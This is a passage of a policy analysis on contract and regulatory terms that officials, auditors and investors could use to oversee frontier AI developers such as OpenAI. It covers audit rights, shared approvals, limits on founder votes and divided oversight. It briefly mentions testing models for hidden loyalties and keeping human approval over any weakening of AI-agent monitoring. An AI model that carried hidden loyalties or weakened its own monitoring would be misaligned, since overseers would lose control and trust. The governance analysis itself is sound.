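Clause 1 of the memorandum makes OpenAI's promise to stay in California subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' legal duties. But Delaware would keep its authority if OpenAI moved its offices, and reincorporating elsewhere could require the nonprofit's approval. A developer without a charitable parent, such as SpaceX, can leave a state much more easily.

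Companies have less reason to refuse records and shared approvals than to refuse profit caps, because these measures take nothing from investors. They still have drawbacks for companies. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures make staff less productive, which discourages companies from adopting them. Executives may also object because the measures would limit their own freedom. An official could ask for the records first, since providing them should be little burden to an honest management. A refusal would be a reason to press harder, though not proof of bad intentions.

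### Whether the terms would go out of date

Measures of AI progress go out of date quickly. Pistillo and colleagues think the share of code written by AI is nearly useless as a measure now that it exceeds 90% at Anthropic. A clause requiring two human approvals for every experiment might have been sensible in 2024 but would be unworkable with 30,000 agents.

It is better to keep the rights fixed and update the details. An auditor's right to see the logs should last, but the list of tests can change every two years. If the clause expired when the parties could not agree on an update, OpenAI could get rid of it by refusing to negotiate, so both sides need a reason to find a replacement. Humans could keep control of a few decisions throughout, such as approving a very large training run or weakening the monitoring of AI agents.

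### Whether restraint would help rivals

A developer that waits for approvals may fall behind one that does not. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Requiring a second human for every task would add a lot of delay, and a less careful rival might end up with the most capable systems, which could concentrate power further.

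This is a reason to apply slow controls only to a few decisions with large effects. Keeping a log or testing a finished model for hidden loyalties delays the work much less. Some safeguards may help a company compete, because access controls that stop a disloyal executive from tampering with its models also stop foreign spies. Officials can reduce the remaining competitive disadvantage by asking several developers together for the same terms, as the White House did with the lighter duties in its Accord.

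### Whether someone could capture the outside controls

An outside controller may become another small group with too much power. An attorney general could relax enforcement in exchange for local jobs, a president could use inspections to punish a critical company, and the organisers of a campaign for safeguards could use it to put their allies in charge of a laboratory.

The redrafted clauses are meant to limit this danger by dividing oversight among several parties. The auditor can inspect but not give orders, two attorneys general from different states receive the notice, and a judge decides whether to block a change. None of them can tell OpenAI what to do with a model. Forethought recommends similar protections for any future AI project led by the government, including a board with members from several institutions, outside audits, and powers that expire unless renewed.

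These precautions would not stop officials from leaking what they learned or harassing a company with repeated requests. They would also fail if the same faction controlled both states' offices and influenced the court. Nobody has tried such an arrangement at a frontier developer, so the case for dividing power rests on experience with other institutions.

### Which moments ahead suit which terms

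The attorneys general can act before any new deal. Clause 18 lets California help set the agenda for its regular meetings with OpenAI and requires the company to provide timely information about its operations. Bonta or his successor could use those meetings to ask for most of the contents of the redrafted report. OpenAI could decline to publish them, but it would be refusing the official who is investigating it.

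The White House Accord offers another early opportunity, because its signatories have yet to set their minimum internal standards. Shared approvals and records of internal use would fit well in those standards. Boards could also insist that the companies' new outside auditors examine executives' access as well as the models' behaviour. The companies can ignore these requests, but a state could more easily make a standard compulsory later if several of them had already adopted it voluntarily.

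OpenAI's planned listing is the best known opportunity to seek the two redrafted clauses. If OpenAI needs the states to modify the 2025 agreements before it lists, the states can ask for the new terms in return. Otherwise, investors would have to demand them. Investors are better placed to ask for limits on founder votes than for audits of models, because they already negotiate over votes. A modest limit would make any special votes expire after seven years unless the other shareholders renewed them. It is too late to ask this of SpaceX or Anthropic, where the founders would have to agree to weaken their own position.

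A federal stake in OpenAI would call for limits on the government. Not for Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether the proposed 5% would come from new shares or from the nonprofit's holding. The nonprofit could insist on new shares that carry no special votes and no early access to models. No agreement with a developer can impose rules on logging and whistleblowers in government, so the most promising place for those rules is the bills Congress passes each year for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

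Outsiders can probably obtain the most intrusive terms, such as a resident monitor or a second approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, only when a developer urgently needs money or wants to merge with a rival. A lender could demand them as a condition of a rescue. A competition authority could ask for shared access to models if that would preserve competition, but it would have more trouble justifying controls on executives. Neither will have long to draft the terms once negotiations begin.
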